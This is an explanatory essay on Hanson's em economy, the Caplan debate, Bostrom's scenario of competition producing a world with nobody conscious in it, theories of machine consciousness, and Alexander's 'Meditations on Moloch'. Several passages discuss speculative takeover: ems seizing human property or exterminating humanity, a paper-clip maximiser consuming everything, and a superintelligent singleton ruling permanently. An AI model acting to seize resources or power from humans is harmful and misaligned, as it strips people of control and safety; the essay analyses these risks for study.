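Hanson argues that ems would be poor but spared the usual miseries of poverty, such as hunger and illness, and would spend their free time in beautiful virtual places. There would also be a great many of them, which matters to a utilitarian who counts how many creatures have lives worth living. He compares an em who prefers many poor copies to one rich one with parents who give up money and leisure to have children. He asks readers who dislike em values to consider that world from an em's point of view before disowning such descendants.

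Alexander replies that *Brave New World* also has little crime, plenty of food and full employment. He grants that a utilitarian would struggle to object to ems who are happy to work eighteen hours a day, but he won't give up his own values just because selection has produced people with different ones. Another problem is that low wages select for people who are willing to work, and they may not be happy. Hanson's best answer is his story of the lawyer, who agrees to be copied only if she thinks the copy's life will be worth living. This protects the copy as long as the lawyer is free to refuse.

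### Could an em refuse?

Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, doubted that ems would have this freedom. In a list of criticisms published in June 2016, he asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and threaten the copies with pain to make them work.

Caplan gave his full reasoning that July. He argued that most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them. People would decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Past slave owners often had to hold back, because they could not tell a lazy slave from one doing his best, and impossible quotas meant ruinous punishments. An em's owner could learn what its best was by running a few dozen copies under threat of death and seeing what they achieved. Revolt would be unlikely because owners would breed ems for docility.

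Hanson answered with a review of the economic literature in *The Future of Slavery*. Owners used pain mostly for simple work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton, and gave slaves more control and some reward when a job needed judgement. Hanson expects most em jobs to need judgement. He adds that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so successful people would have to volunteer for them, and they would not do so if it meant slavery. The book also notes that an owner gains little from a slave when free competitors already work for barely more than the cost of hardware.

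Some of Hanson's history was unreliable. He put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but the 1860 census counted nearly four million in the slave states, about a third of their population. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complained that some of the review's statements were wrong.

The two economists also disagreed about whether fear can make people do difficult work well. Caplan (2016) cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly under threat of execution. Hanson cited motivation research finding that threats of pain are useful only for the most routine physical work, and Caplan replied that the research concerns workers who are free to quit. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, pointed out that an owner who checked on ems once a day would leave them alone for about three years at a time, as the ems experience time.

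Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, a single productive em in slavery would be enough to fill a whole slave sector with its copies. This is the same argument as the one about the lawyers, except that an owner makes the decision instead of the upload. The outcome would depend on whether slavery is legal and profitable, and hardly at all on how many people would refuse it. Nobody has evidence on whether slavery would be profitable with workers whom an employer can copy, test and reset.

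Caplan thought that the copied minds' docility would undermine most of the book, because Hanson reasons from how people behave today. Hanson reports in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan checked five random pages and judged 80% of their content wrong. Hanson went through the same objections and put the figure at 63%.

### Growth, and the safety of the retired

Caplan called the monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules alone could prevent it, as could shortages of natural resources or any important task that ems did badly. He gave ems a 1% chance of appearing within a century and, if they did, a one-in-a-million chance of making the economy double monthly. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming and before industry, and that a city or country that removed its obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan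 answered that repeated doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks.

Caplan is persuasive about the speed, but the fall in wages does not depend on it. Wages fall whenever employers can add copies faster than the demand for labour grows, and slow growth in demand makes that easier. Slow growth would, however, weaken the promise that everyone with savings will soon be a millionaire.

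Washington Monthly reported that the economist Tyler Cowen, also of George Mason, did not think the em future would happen at all, and the magazine's reviewer agreed.

Hanson hopes that ems would leave people alone for the same reasons that workers today do not kill pensioners and take their savings. Ems and humans would share a legal and financial system, and ems would be reluctant to weaken rules that also protected them. Caplan objects that a human year is a very long time for an em. He calculates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be about 40%. That is the chance over roughly a hundred generations. At Hanson's typical em speed, a human year contains only forty generations of 25 years, so the chance would be 18%, which is still alarming.

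Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He and Caplan debated publicly in October 2016, and Caplan later reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

His own earlier advice makes the hope look weaker. In 1994 he observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and recommended letting uploads live and work among ordinary people. In *The Age of Em*, however, the ems live in their own cities, and a typical em experiences almost seventeen hours while a person takes one minute to answer its question.

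Caplan nevertheless hopes that the age of em will come. He does not believe ems would be conscious, so he thinks the docile slaves he predicts would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, and people would become safe and fabulously rich. Hanson deliberately leaves consciousness out of the book. But his utilitarian argument depends on ems being conscious, because trillions of lives add nothing to total welfare if nobody experiences them.

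## How could competition leave a rich world with nobody conscious in it?

Bostrom made consciousness a central question in *The Future of Human Evolution*, twelve years before Hanson left it out of *The Age of Em*. A being is conscious, in this sense, if its life feels like something from the inside. Bostrom described how competition among uploads might produce a world far richer and more intelligent than today's, but with nobody conscious in it.

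He offered this as a reason to distrust what he called the Panglossian view, after Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that everything is for the best. This view holds that evolution has such a good record that people can trust it to keep producing good results. It started with unconscious replicators and produced minds, language and reason, and then culture and technology brought longer lives and more wealth.

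Bostrom's first objection is that this record may be luck. Suppose life dies out early on 999 of every thousand planets where it appears. The inhabitants of the thousandth planet would look back on an unbroken rise from microbes to intelligent beings, just as people on Earth do. They would see the same record if life nearly always made that rise, so they could not tell from their history whether it was common or rare. Some philosophers dispute this step because they think a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which observers are common.

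His second objection, which doesn't depend on that dispute, is that even a reliable trend can end when the conditions behind it change. Consciousness and play evolved in animals that had to find mates and raise young, and uploads would do neither.

### The Mindless Outsourcers

The first of Bostrom's two scenarios begins with uploads that are conscious and recognisably human. Neuroscience advances until engineers can isolate the module for a single faculty, such as arithmetic, from one upload and connect it to another. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, which encourages further standardisation.

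Uploads then start to outsource their mental functions. One upload stops doing arithmetic because a specialist firm does it better, and later hires a language module to do its talking. Eventually it pays for an "executive module" to examine its goals and manage its life. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, which Bostrom compares to knitting one's own cardigans. Uploads that outsource everything are more efficient and gradually outcompete those that think for themselves.

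Each purchase makes sense, and no single purchase has to make a person disappear, but after enough of them only services trading with one another remain. Bostrom points out that people already live among complex things they don't think are conscious. A corporation contains people, but few people think it has feelings beyond theirs. On a smaller scale, a surgeon who removes a damaged piece of brain does not wrong the piece. An economy made up only of things like these would be what Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society".

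He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, because whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon makes no fundamental moral difference to him. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if the machines that replaced us had no welfare of their own.

Bostrom recognises that the scenario fails if minds cannot be split into modules so easily. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might need a matching executive module. The most efficient bundle of abilities could then be about the size of a human mind. He cites the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when they could buy everything on the market. Coase answered that buying has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing terms, so a firm does a job itself whenever that is cheaper.

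The same calculation applies to a mind. Suppose an upload spends 10 cents of computing on a piece of accounting. If a module charges 2 cents for the same work, and putting the problem in standard form and checking the answer costs another 3 cents, the upload halves its bill by using the module. A module might also charge only 2 cents to work out how to comfort an old friend, but it would first need information about decades of friendship, and supplying that might cost 20 cents. On these figures, uploads would outsource their accounting but still work out for themselves how to comfort their friends.

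Bostrom answers that such drawbacks reflect present limits. Human brains bundle their abilities partly because one brain can't use another's neurons. Uploads could send each other huge amounts of information and copy modules at will, so the best design might no longer resemble a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to be confident either way.

A person who uses a calculator is still conscious, and an upload that outsourced nearly all of its thinking could in principle keep a small conscious core that enjoyed the results of others' work. The scenario requires competition to remove that core too. This would happen if the core used computing power without bringing in income, because a rival without a core could undercut the upload by the cost of that computing power.

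### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but give up nearly everything that makes life worthwhile, including humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, friendship and parenting. People enjoy these things because wanting them was adaptive in the human past. In future, fitness might instead depend on "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

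Play is an activity that could lose its function. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that play occurs mainly in young animals, which use it to practise skills they will need later. An upload copied from a trained adult would already have those skills.

This scenario could be better or worse than the first. If the workers in the first scenario mildly enjoy their drudgery, their world contains some good, which a world without consciousness would lack. If they suffer, a world with nobody conscious in it would be preferable.

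In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala treats both scenarios as cases where people lose a limit that had protected them. At present, nobody can hand over their judgement to a module, however profitable that would be, and no employer can replace a workforce with copies of its best member. Sotala expects technology to remove such limits one by one and doubts that anyone will prevent the consequences.

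Bostrom is much more cautious. He writes that his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen", and that we have no strong reason to think evolution will or won't take such a course by default. He wants to replace the Panglossian's confidence that evolution will go well with agnosticism. It is therefore a misreading to cite the paper as a forecast, and showing that its scenarios are unlikely would not refute him. His case for a singleton applies only if evolution would otherwise go wrong.

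### Would art survive as a way of showing off?

It's strange that art and jokes survived natural selection if they are so wasteful. People in the Stone Age painted and danced even though they lived close to subsistence. Bostrom takes this objection seriously because the usual explanation for such behaviour might also apply to digital minds.

Extravagant displays can prove qualities that observers cannot see directly. A peacock's tail is heavy and conspicuous. A healthy bird can carry it and still escape from predators, but a sick one can't, so a peahen that prefers long tails gets a healthy mate. A witty poem or an expensive party can also show intelligence, wealth or good connections. Digital minds will have hidden qualities that others want to know about too. Bostrom allows that play, and even consciousness, might survive if they were reliable signs of something useful.

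He gives reasons to doubt this. Many natural displays exist to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Digital minds may also have easier ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches. In future, an auditing firm might inspect a mind directly or watch it perform in simulated tests. Such an audit would still be hard to fake, but an honest mind could pass it without writing poetry.

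Finally, many displays have no value in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. Young men sometimes prove their toughness through gang violence. Bostrom says nobody knows whether digital minds, if they kept showing off, would produce something valuable like the nightingale's song or something more like the toad's croak.

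The point about mates is the weakest of the three. An upload with no interest in sex still needs employers, lenders and allies, and might try to impress them. So the argument depends mostly on auditing, which members of the reading group questioned in the comments on *Superintelligence 17*. One asked why men don't already attract women with an app from the accountants Ernst & Young that certifies their wealth, fitness and social skills. Others replied that the first man to try it would look weird, and that people like to signal the same quality in several ways. Another pointed out that a man who showed his date a bank statement would reveal his lack of tact as well as his wealth.

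The bank statement is a good example of what an audit of wealth leaves out, but it applies less well to uploads, because an auditor could run a copy of an upload through a thousand simulated dinner parties and report exactly how tactful it was. Privacy is a bigger obstacle to auditing, since an upload that lets a stranger inspect its code risks giving away the skills it earns its living with. A good joke shows the upload's wit without revealing how it works. Auditing would therefore replace display only if uploads had auditors they could trust.

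A professional artist in the same discussion found Bostrom's account of art chilling and said that art is anti-utilitarian by nature. That may describe why people make art, but someone who paints for love can still have inherited that love from ancestors whose painting impressed others. Bostrom's argument depends on whether minds that love painting will do as well as minds that don't.

### The Disneyland in *Superintelligence*

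Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* repeats much of the 2004 paper, often nearly word for word. The module suppliers now have names, such as Gauss-Modules and Coleridge Conversations. Bostrom also makes the thought experiment about life on other planets more extreme, with life failing on 99.9999% of them.

Bostrom adds a shorter route to the same outcome. Engineers might build advanced AI directly, without copying a brain, and its structure could be so unlike a human mind's that it was never conscious. Competition would then only have to favour these machines over people and uploads, without removing consciousness from any existing mind. He also suggests that pleasure and pain might disappear before consciousness does, because a complex artificial agent might work better with an explicit numerical statement of its goals than with rewards that feel good.

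The 2004 paper calls the result an uninhabited society, and the book adds the image that made it famous, "A Disneyland without children" (p. 173). Many people misquote this as "A Disneyland with no children", a wording that appeared as early as 13 July 2014 in Alexander's blog post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, which cites the same page. Raemon (2022) also uses "with no children" in *Takeoff & Takeover*, a collection of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, and shortens and rewords the sentences before it while crediting them to Bostrom. The changes hardly affect the meaning.

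Alexander was more pessimistic than Bostrom. He thought that brutal competition among minds able to edit themselves would necessarily remove everything that was not as productive as possible, including love, family and hobbies. He looked for some hope in what might emerge from the competition itself. If the competitors became tiny, fast and purely reflexive, he suggested, an outsider might mistake their economy for a strange new kind of physics. Patterns could form in it, as they do in the Game of Life, a simple grid program that can produce self-copying shapes, and these patterns might evolve and eventually think.

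Alexander warned that the post descended into "total crackpottery", but it shows that an economy whose individual members feel nothing might still contain consciousness on some larger scale. The new minds would inherit nothing from human culture, and Alexander expected that they might fall into the same kind of competition.

### Would efficient workers enjoy their work?

If digital workers stay conscious, how they feel matters a great deal, because they could vastly outnumber people. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from the same chapter, warns against judging their feelings by imagining oneself in their place. Working without rest might make a person miserable, but an upload's owner could adjust its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, so its working conditions would reveal little about how it felt. Owners who wanted the highest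 return would choose whatever mood made the upload work best.

The book describes what a typical short-lived worker might experience. He wakes up rested and eager to start, with memories of graduating top of his class, taking a holiday and hearing a rousing speech. He knows he will be gone by evening, but this doesn't bother him much, because employers don't copy workers who are troubled by death.

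Human experience gives some grounds for hope. In surveys around the world, people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4. Their recent feelings are also positive on average, at about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If moderate happiness helped people survive and work, it might help uploads too.

Bostrom doubts that this tells us much. Happiness suited hunter-gatherers on the savanna, and may have spread partly because a cheerful person looked healthy and popular. If so, people are happier than their work alone requires, and an upload with nobody to impress could work with less happiness. For many jobs the most productive mood might be an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. He pictures a runner straining up a steep treadmill, more than 49 years from the next break, which is also death. But he thinks it just as possible that joyful eagerness works best, in which case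 the upload economy "could be quite paradisiacal".

The most productive mood may vary from job to job. Inventors might do best when cheerful and safety inspectors when worried, so average happiness would depend partly on how many inspectors the economy needed. Owners would copy the best worker for each job, so if gloomy workers were even slightly better at one, millions of minds could end up gloomy.

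In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, someone objected that the beautiful virtual places Hanson predicts for ems would last only if they didn't distract from work, since ems who ignored their surroundings would get more done. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being very distracting. He is probably right, because virtual luxury is cheap. But Bostrom's worry is about mood, and ems can be anxious even in luxurious surroundings.

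Since nobody knows which mood competition would favor, Bostrom wants someone to keep the power to intervene if the workers' lives turn out badly. He also suggests giving them a way to die if life becomes worse than death.

### Does selection remove what it does not need?

Competition removes a useless trait only if a mind without it can do the same work with fewer resources, and only if someone is able to build such a mind. If the trait uses no resources, minds that have it do as well as minds that lack it.

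*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) makes a similar point about simulated worlds. If consciousness takes a lot of computing power and has no practical use, most simulated people may be philosophical zombies, which behave like conscious people but feel nothing. But if consciousness is a general side effect of computation, leaving it out would save no computing power.

Bostrom's scenario depends on how the most efficient minds work. Two minds that process information in exactly the same way on the same hardware will cost the same and produce the same output, so a buyer has no reason to prefer one to the other. Competition threatens consciousness only if some cheaper way of organising a mind happens to leave it out.

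People were arguing about this within days of Bostrom announcing his paper on a mailing list in 2004. Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, claimed that human subjectivity comes from irrational habits of thought and poor knowledge of one's own mind. He argued that an agent that could see all its own workings would reason more efficiently and would not have experiences of the human kind. Jeff Medina had objected that removing experience gains nothing, since blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. Medina said that if pain ruins someone's concentration, the problem is the link between pain and attention, which an engineer could change without removing the pain.

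Medina's comparison with blindness is weak because sight supplies information, and nobody has shown that the experience of seeing adds any to what the brain's processing already provides. But Wilson assumes that a mind with complete knowledge of itself would feel nothing, when it might just as well feel more. He also takes comfort in the enormous scope for improving minds without removing subjectivity. That would matter to people free to improve at their own pace, but under fierce competition it would only delay the loss of subjectivity.

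### If experience depends on organisation

The philosopher David Chalmers has given the best-known argument that an upload would be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the finished silicon brain felt nothing, experience either vanished with one chip or faded gradually.

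Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible. A single chip seems too small a change to end experience all at once. If experience faded, someone looking at a bright red shirt would at some stage see only a dull pink, yet sincerely insist that it was bright red, with nothing wrong in their reasoning. He concludes that any system with the same detailed organisation as a conscious brain has the same experiences, whatever it is made of.

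If Chalmers is right, a sufficiently detailed upload is conscious to begin with. But his argument does not show that the Mindless Outsourcers would stay conscious, because they do not keep the same organisation. The chips in his argument preserve every interaction between neurons, whereas an arithmetic module only has to give the right answers and may reach them in a completely different way. An upload could therefore stop being conscious as it bought more modules.

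The loss of consciousness might go unnoticed. Chalmers's patients keep describing their experiences because the chips preserve the original causes of their speech, whereas an outsourcer might keep describing sunsets because it had hired a language module that produced good descriptions of them.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter largely agrees with Chalmers but makes a stronger claim, saying he is confident that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious. If he is right, competition might still produce joyless workers, but it could not produce an advanced economy with nobody conscious in it, as long as some of the economy's parts were intelligent enough. Hutter presents this claim as a personal belief. It does not follow from the argument about chips, which concerns two minds with the same organisation and so cannot show that a very different kind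 of intelligence feels anything. Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, calls it a misunderstanding to assume that sophisticated AI will inevitably be conscious.

### Could expertise make consciousness obsolete?

The philosopher Susan Schneider had already given a reason why more intelligence might mean less consciousness. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien*, which *Nautilus* first published in December 2016, she observes that people are conscious of only a small part of what their brains do. Learning a new task takes conscious attention, but an experienced driver on a familiar road can rely mostly on unconscious processing. A superintelligence would be an expert in everything, so it might do all its thinking unconsciously, and it might eliminate consciousness to become more efficient.

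Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, replied that month in *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?* (2016). He thought Schneider underestimated how many new problems the universe can supply. Mathematical problems can be arbitrarily hard, and an intelligent rival creates new problems. However clever competitors became, each would gain by being slightly cleverer than the rest.

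In Bostrom's scenario, competition pushes agents to drop anything that doesn't help them compete. If creative thought needs consciousness, the same competition could protect consciousness by favoring agents that have it. This protection would disappear if one agent defeated all the others, as a commenter on Schwitzgebel's post expected. Schwitzgebel doubted that one agent could suppress every competitor across such vast distances.

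But copying limits how much consciousness this would preserve. Bostrom expects employers to train a few workers intensively and then make millions of copies of the best. If only learning needs consciousness, a few conscious trainees could do the learning while their millions of unconscious copies served customers as automatically as the driver handles a familiar road.

Schwitzgebel's second reason for hope was that a large mind has to share information among its parts to coordinate what they do. Several leading theories associate consciousness with this kind of sharing. In global workspace theory, for example, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. If such a theory is right, an efficient mind might stay conscious simply because it needs to be coherent.

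A commenter who had built software of this kind saw nothing special about its routines for sharing information and doubted that they would produce experience. Schwitzgebel said he did not think sharing was enough for consciousness in every system. Another difficulty is that the Mindless Outsourcers coordinate partly through trade. Markets coordinate millions of people without any one mind knowing what all of them know, and separate modules might do the same.

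### If consciousness needs a living body

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation alone can produce consciousness. He connects experience with how living things regulate their bodies to stay alive, and points out that a computer simulation of a storm does not make anything wet. A perfect simulation of a brain might likewise behave intelligently and feel nothing.

If uploads are never conscious, they have no consciousness to outsource, as they do in Bostrom's story. The loss would happen earlier, when people had their brains scanned or when uploads took their place. Anyone who uploaded to keep up with the competition would leave behind only a convincing imitation. Hanson's em economy would be a "Disneyland without children" from the start, even if the ems seemed happy.

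If only living creatures can be conscious, competition could still empty the world of consciousness by rewarding people for uploading and employers for choosing uploads. Taxing outsourcing to protect human-like uploads, as Bostrom suggests, would not prevent this, because keeping consciousness in the world would require keeping living creatures in it.

Schneider takes a similar possibility seriously. Carbon seems to suit complex life better than silicon does, so she thinks it might also suit consciousness better. She proposes watching patients who receive silicon brain implants. If a chip replaced an area involved in conscious experience and the patient reported losing some of that experience, silicon might be the wrong material for consciousness. But the test would be hard to interpret. A patient who reports a loss is behaving differently, so the chip may have failed to do the job of the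 tissue it replaced. If it did that job perfectly, the patient would report nothing unusual, even if some experience had been lost.

### What recent work adds

Most specialists think that digital consciousness is at least possible. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports a survey on how likely it is that computer systems could, in principle, have subjective experience. The median answer from 66 participants was 90%, and the most common was 100%. Some argued that silicon could perform the functions that underlie consciousness in brains, and others that it would be parochial to think only biological systems can be conscious. One reason for doubt was that an undiscovered theory might rule out digital minds. These answers count against Seth's view, but they leave Bostrom's scenario open, because a world where conscious machines are possible may still fill up with machines that aren't conscious.

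Opinions about particular systems vary far more. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, the neuroscientist Hoel (2026) notes that scientists have proposed hundreds of theories of consciousness and agree on none. Some researchers combine many theories into a single probability that a given system is conscious. Hoel says the latest such model can give anything from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions.

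He also describes an experiment that bears directly on whether useful thought can occur without consciousness. Anthropic's researchers identified what they regarded as a global workspace inside Claude, the company's language model, and disabled much of it. Claude kept most of its command of language, but it became worse at multi-step reasoning and used less introspective and first-person language.

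If that workspace had anything to do with consciousness, the result supports both Bostrom and Schwitzgebel. A firm that needed only fluent text could do without the workspace and lose little, which is how Bostrom imagines competition working, but one that needed careful reasoning would pay to keep it, as Schwitzgebel would expect. Critics dispute whether the structure in Claude fits global workspace theory, and Hoel cautions that models of this type can partly repair themselves after such interventions. The experiment also tested only a model trained with a workspace, and a model designed without one might reason in another way.

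Hoel wants engineers to build AI that is as unlikely as possible to be conscious. His clearest example is a lookup table, which stores a reply to every possible input and simply looks up the right one. He argues that almost no serious theory of consciousness could apply to it, because it has hardly any inner workings.

A lookup table would also be far too inefficient for competition to produce. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything able to hold a conversation on affordable hardware must compress what it knows into some internal structure. It is an open question whether the most efficient such structure would be conscious.

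Engineers already cut computing costs by training shallower networks to imitate deeper ones, reusing stored results and replacing some calculations with small tables. They didn't develop these methods to prevent consciousness, but Hoel thinks many of them could reduce a system's potential for it, which is his goal. If he is right, firms might move closer to Bostrom's empty world just by trying to cut their computing bills.

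Firms might also take those steps on purpose. Schneider expected in 2016 that companies would avoid building conscious machines to keep the public from accusing them of keeping robot slaves. Hoel thinks companies should avoid it, because machines that feel nothing cannot suffer and, he argues, would have no grounds for putting their own interests above those of humans. He imagines a world where unconscious machines serve conscious people. But if competition later pushed the people out and left only those machines, nobody conscious would remain.

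Customers could counter this competitive pressure if they preferred conscious workers. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that a concert audience might want a musician who really experiences the music, and might regard an unconscious performer as a high-powered jukebox. Conscious workers could then charge more, at least while there were conscious customers with money to spend. But an unconscious musician could claim to love the music just as convincingly, and nobody has a test that would tell the audience which kind they were hearing.

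## What does the essay "Meditations on Moloch" argue?

On 30 July 2014, seventeen days after his post about Bostrom's Disneyland, Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch" on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Much of the essay is about ordinary life, including fish farms, school districts, military budgets and Congress. Alexander argues that the competition Bostrom feared among uploads already shapes them, and that better technology will make it far more destructive.

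The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", which blames the misery of modern cities on Moloch, a god to whom people in the Hebrew Bible sacrifice children. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the puzzle of who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. He thinks nobody does, and that imagining a demon in charge makes it easier to notice that no one is.

He illustrates this with a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen hates the rules, but each obeys and enforces them for fear of being killed by the others.

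### How a multipolar trap works

Alexander argues that in any contest to get as much as possible of something, which he calls X, a chance eventually arises to get more X by sacrificing something else that people value. Competitors who take the chance displace those who don't, until everyone left has made the sacrifice. Their relative positions are then about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap and expects it to repeat until there is nothing left to trade away.

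In one example, a few rats land on an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until there are ten thousand of them, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, so fewer of its members die. Suppose this sect starts with only 1% of the rats but leaves 10% more surviving young per generation than the artists do. The two groups are equal in size after about 48 generations, and after 145 the number of artists has fallen below one.

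Understanding the problem does not help the rats. If some of them realize that the island's nuts are about to run out and eat less, greedier rats eat what they saved and outbreed them. A sect that campaigns for restraint also loses, because other sects spend that time eating.

Another example is a garment maker who would like to pay his workers more. Suppose he sells shirts for $5 each, of which $2 goes on wages and 10 cents is profit. A 10% raise would add 20 cents to the cost of a shirt. He would then either lose 10 cents on each shirt or have to charge more than his rivals and lose his customers. Many of his rivals may want to raise wages too, but none can afford to without a guarantee that the rest will follow. Alexander stresses that keeping wages low for this reason is different from greed.

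Unlike the rats, the garment maker keeps his values. He still wants to pay his workers more and would do so if the law made everyone pay more, whereas the island eventually has no rats left who care about art.

### Fourteen examples

Alexander gives ten examples of intense competition, including the prisoner's dilemma and the dollar auction. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. In a dollar auction, the top two bidders both pay their bids, but only the higher bidder gets the dollar. Someone who has bid 95 cents against a rival's dollar loses 95 cents by stopping but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05, so the bidding can climb far above a dollar.

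| Example | What a competitor gains | What everyone loses | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A shorter sentence | Light sentences for both | They serve longer |
| Dollar auction | A chance to recover a bid | Much more than a dollar | They lose their last bid |
| Fish farms on one lake | The price of a filter | Clean water | They earn less than polluters |
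| Rats on an island | Food | Art | They die out |
| Garment makers | Customers | Decent wages | They go bankrupt |
| Two-income families | A house near good schools | Time with their children | They live near worse schools |
| Early farming | A larger population | Health and leisure | They die, move away or take up farming |
| Arms races | Safety from neighbours | Money for health and education | They risk invasion |
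| Cancer | More copies of a cell | The body's life | Tumour cells crowd them out |
| Local tax competition | Businesses | Tax revenue and regulation | They lose businesses and jobs |

Alexander's last four examples are education, science, corporate welfare and Congress. In these, something like social stigma keeps competition from becoming as fierce as in the earlier ones. People don't fall to subsistence, but they still can't fix an obviously bad arrangement. If only one scientist adopts stricter statistics, she will report fewer striking results than her colleagues. A journal that prints negative findings looks duller than one that prints only discoveries. Alexander reports that only 9% of Americans approved of Congress, but 62% of those who could name their own representative approved of that person. Each member wins votes by serving one district at the expense of the rest.

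### Where the river ends

Alexander argues that institutions follow incentives the way rainwater follows the slope of the land to the sea, without anyone planning the route. He says he saw this from the top of a tall building in Las Vegas, where he could think of no philosophy that would justify building casinos with indoor copies of Venice and Rome in a desert. The casinos exist because gambling exploits a quirk of the brain's reward system, and because whoever builds one gets slightly richer.

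Alexander lists four things that have so far slowed the loss of human values to competition: spare resources, physical limits, the need for firms and politicians to please people, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three, and he doubts that coordination will be strong enough to make up for this. He thinks that unless people make an extraordinary effort, the process will end in one of two ways.

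In one outcome, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned about for years, a single superintelligent AI maximises something worthless, such as the number of paper clips, and uses up everything else in the process. The other outcome is Hanson's economy of copied minds, except that these minds can edit their own code and delete even their wish for art. Alexander quotes a poem by Zack Davis in which a copied mind that drafts contracts starts to wonder where the economy came from, and a managerial copy resets it for asking. The last thing sacrificed is consciousness, which Alexander illustrates by quoting Bostrom's Disneyland passage.

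Alexander admits that Hanson does not consider this a nightmare. He also goes further than Hanson, who expected ems to keep every major human capacity in some form. Minds that can rewrite themselves freely are closer to what Bostrom described.

The paper-clip machine doesn't fit Alexander's own definition of a trap, though he calls it "the ultimate trap", because a single AI with no rivals doesn't have to sacrifice anything to compete. In his account, the disaster happens because the AI's makers weren't clever enough to give it the right goal. Both endings involve pressure towards one goal at the expense of everything else.

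The difference affects whether a deal is possible. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that even people willing to hand the universe to some higher purpose could keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, with almost no loss to that purpose. A single AI could agree to this if its goals allowed it. Alexander points out that competitors could not, because nobody can make the promise on behalf of all of them.

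### The walled garden and the Gardener

Alexander writes that "the opposite of a trap is a garden", meaning a place where one authority decides what grows. He agrees with much of a proposal by Warg Franklin, who hoped that a well-ordered society could control markets, war and the spread of ideas inside its own borders, even if the rest of the world did not. Franklin was one of the neoreactionaries, a group of online writers who wanted strong hierarchical rule instead of democracy.

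Alexander argues that the rest of the world would destroy even a community that banned dangerous research and put human interests above profit. The community would still face foreign armies, diseases, ideas and exports. It could lose to outsiders, copy them, or spend more and more of its resources on keeping them out. Spending more on defenses would leave less for whatever they were supposed to protect, and the stronger the outsiders became, the fewer choices the community would have about how to live.

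Alexander concludes that a garden is safe only if nothing is outside it. His solution is "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He takes from Bostrom the idea that a machine smarter than its designers could design a still smarter one, and so on, until the latest machine was far ahead of everyone else. That machine could then rule permanently as a singleton, but only if it pulled ahead quickly. Alexander says that if several machines pulled ahead at about the same time, "we would be super-doomed".

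Another blogger, Hurlock, had accused people who think this way of wanting to rule the universe. Alexander admits this, but he wants humanity, or something that respects humanity, to rule it rather than himself. He argues that the real arrogance is expecting blind forces to care about human values or to bargain over them.

### Are the examples all one thing?

Jonah Wilberg complains in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2025) that the essay never makes clear what Moloch is. Readers usually take it to mean a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by cooperating but each person gains more by not cooperating. Wilberg suggests a narrower meaning from evolutionary game theory, where each player has a fixed strategy rather than choosing one, and strategies that score higher leave more copies.

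Suppose two players who cooperate score 3 each, and two who defect score 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. In a population with 90% cooperators, a cooperator scores 2.7 on average and a defector 4.6. If players with higher scores leave more copies of themselves, defectors multiply until they are the whole population, and everyone then scores 1. Kindness can't prevent this, because kind players cooperate and so leave fewer copies than defectors do.

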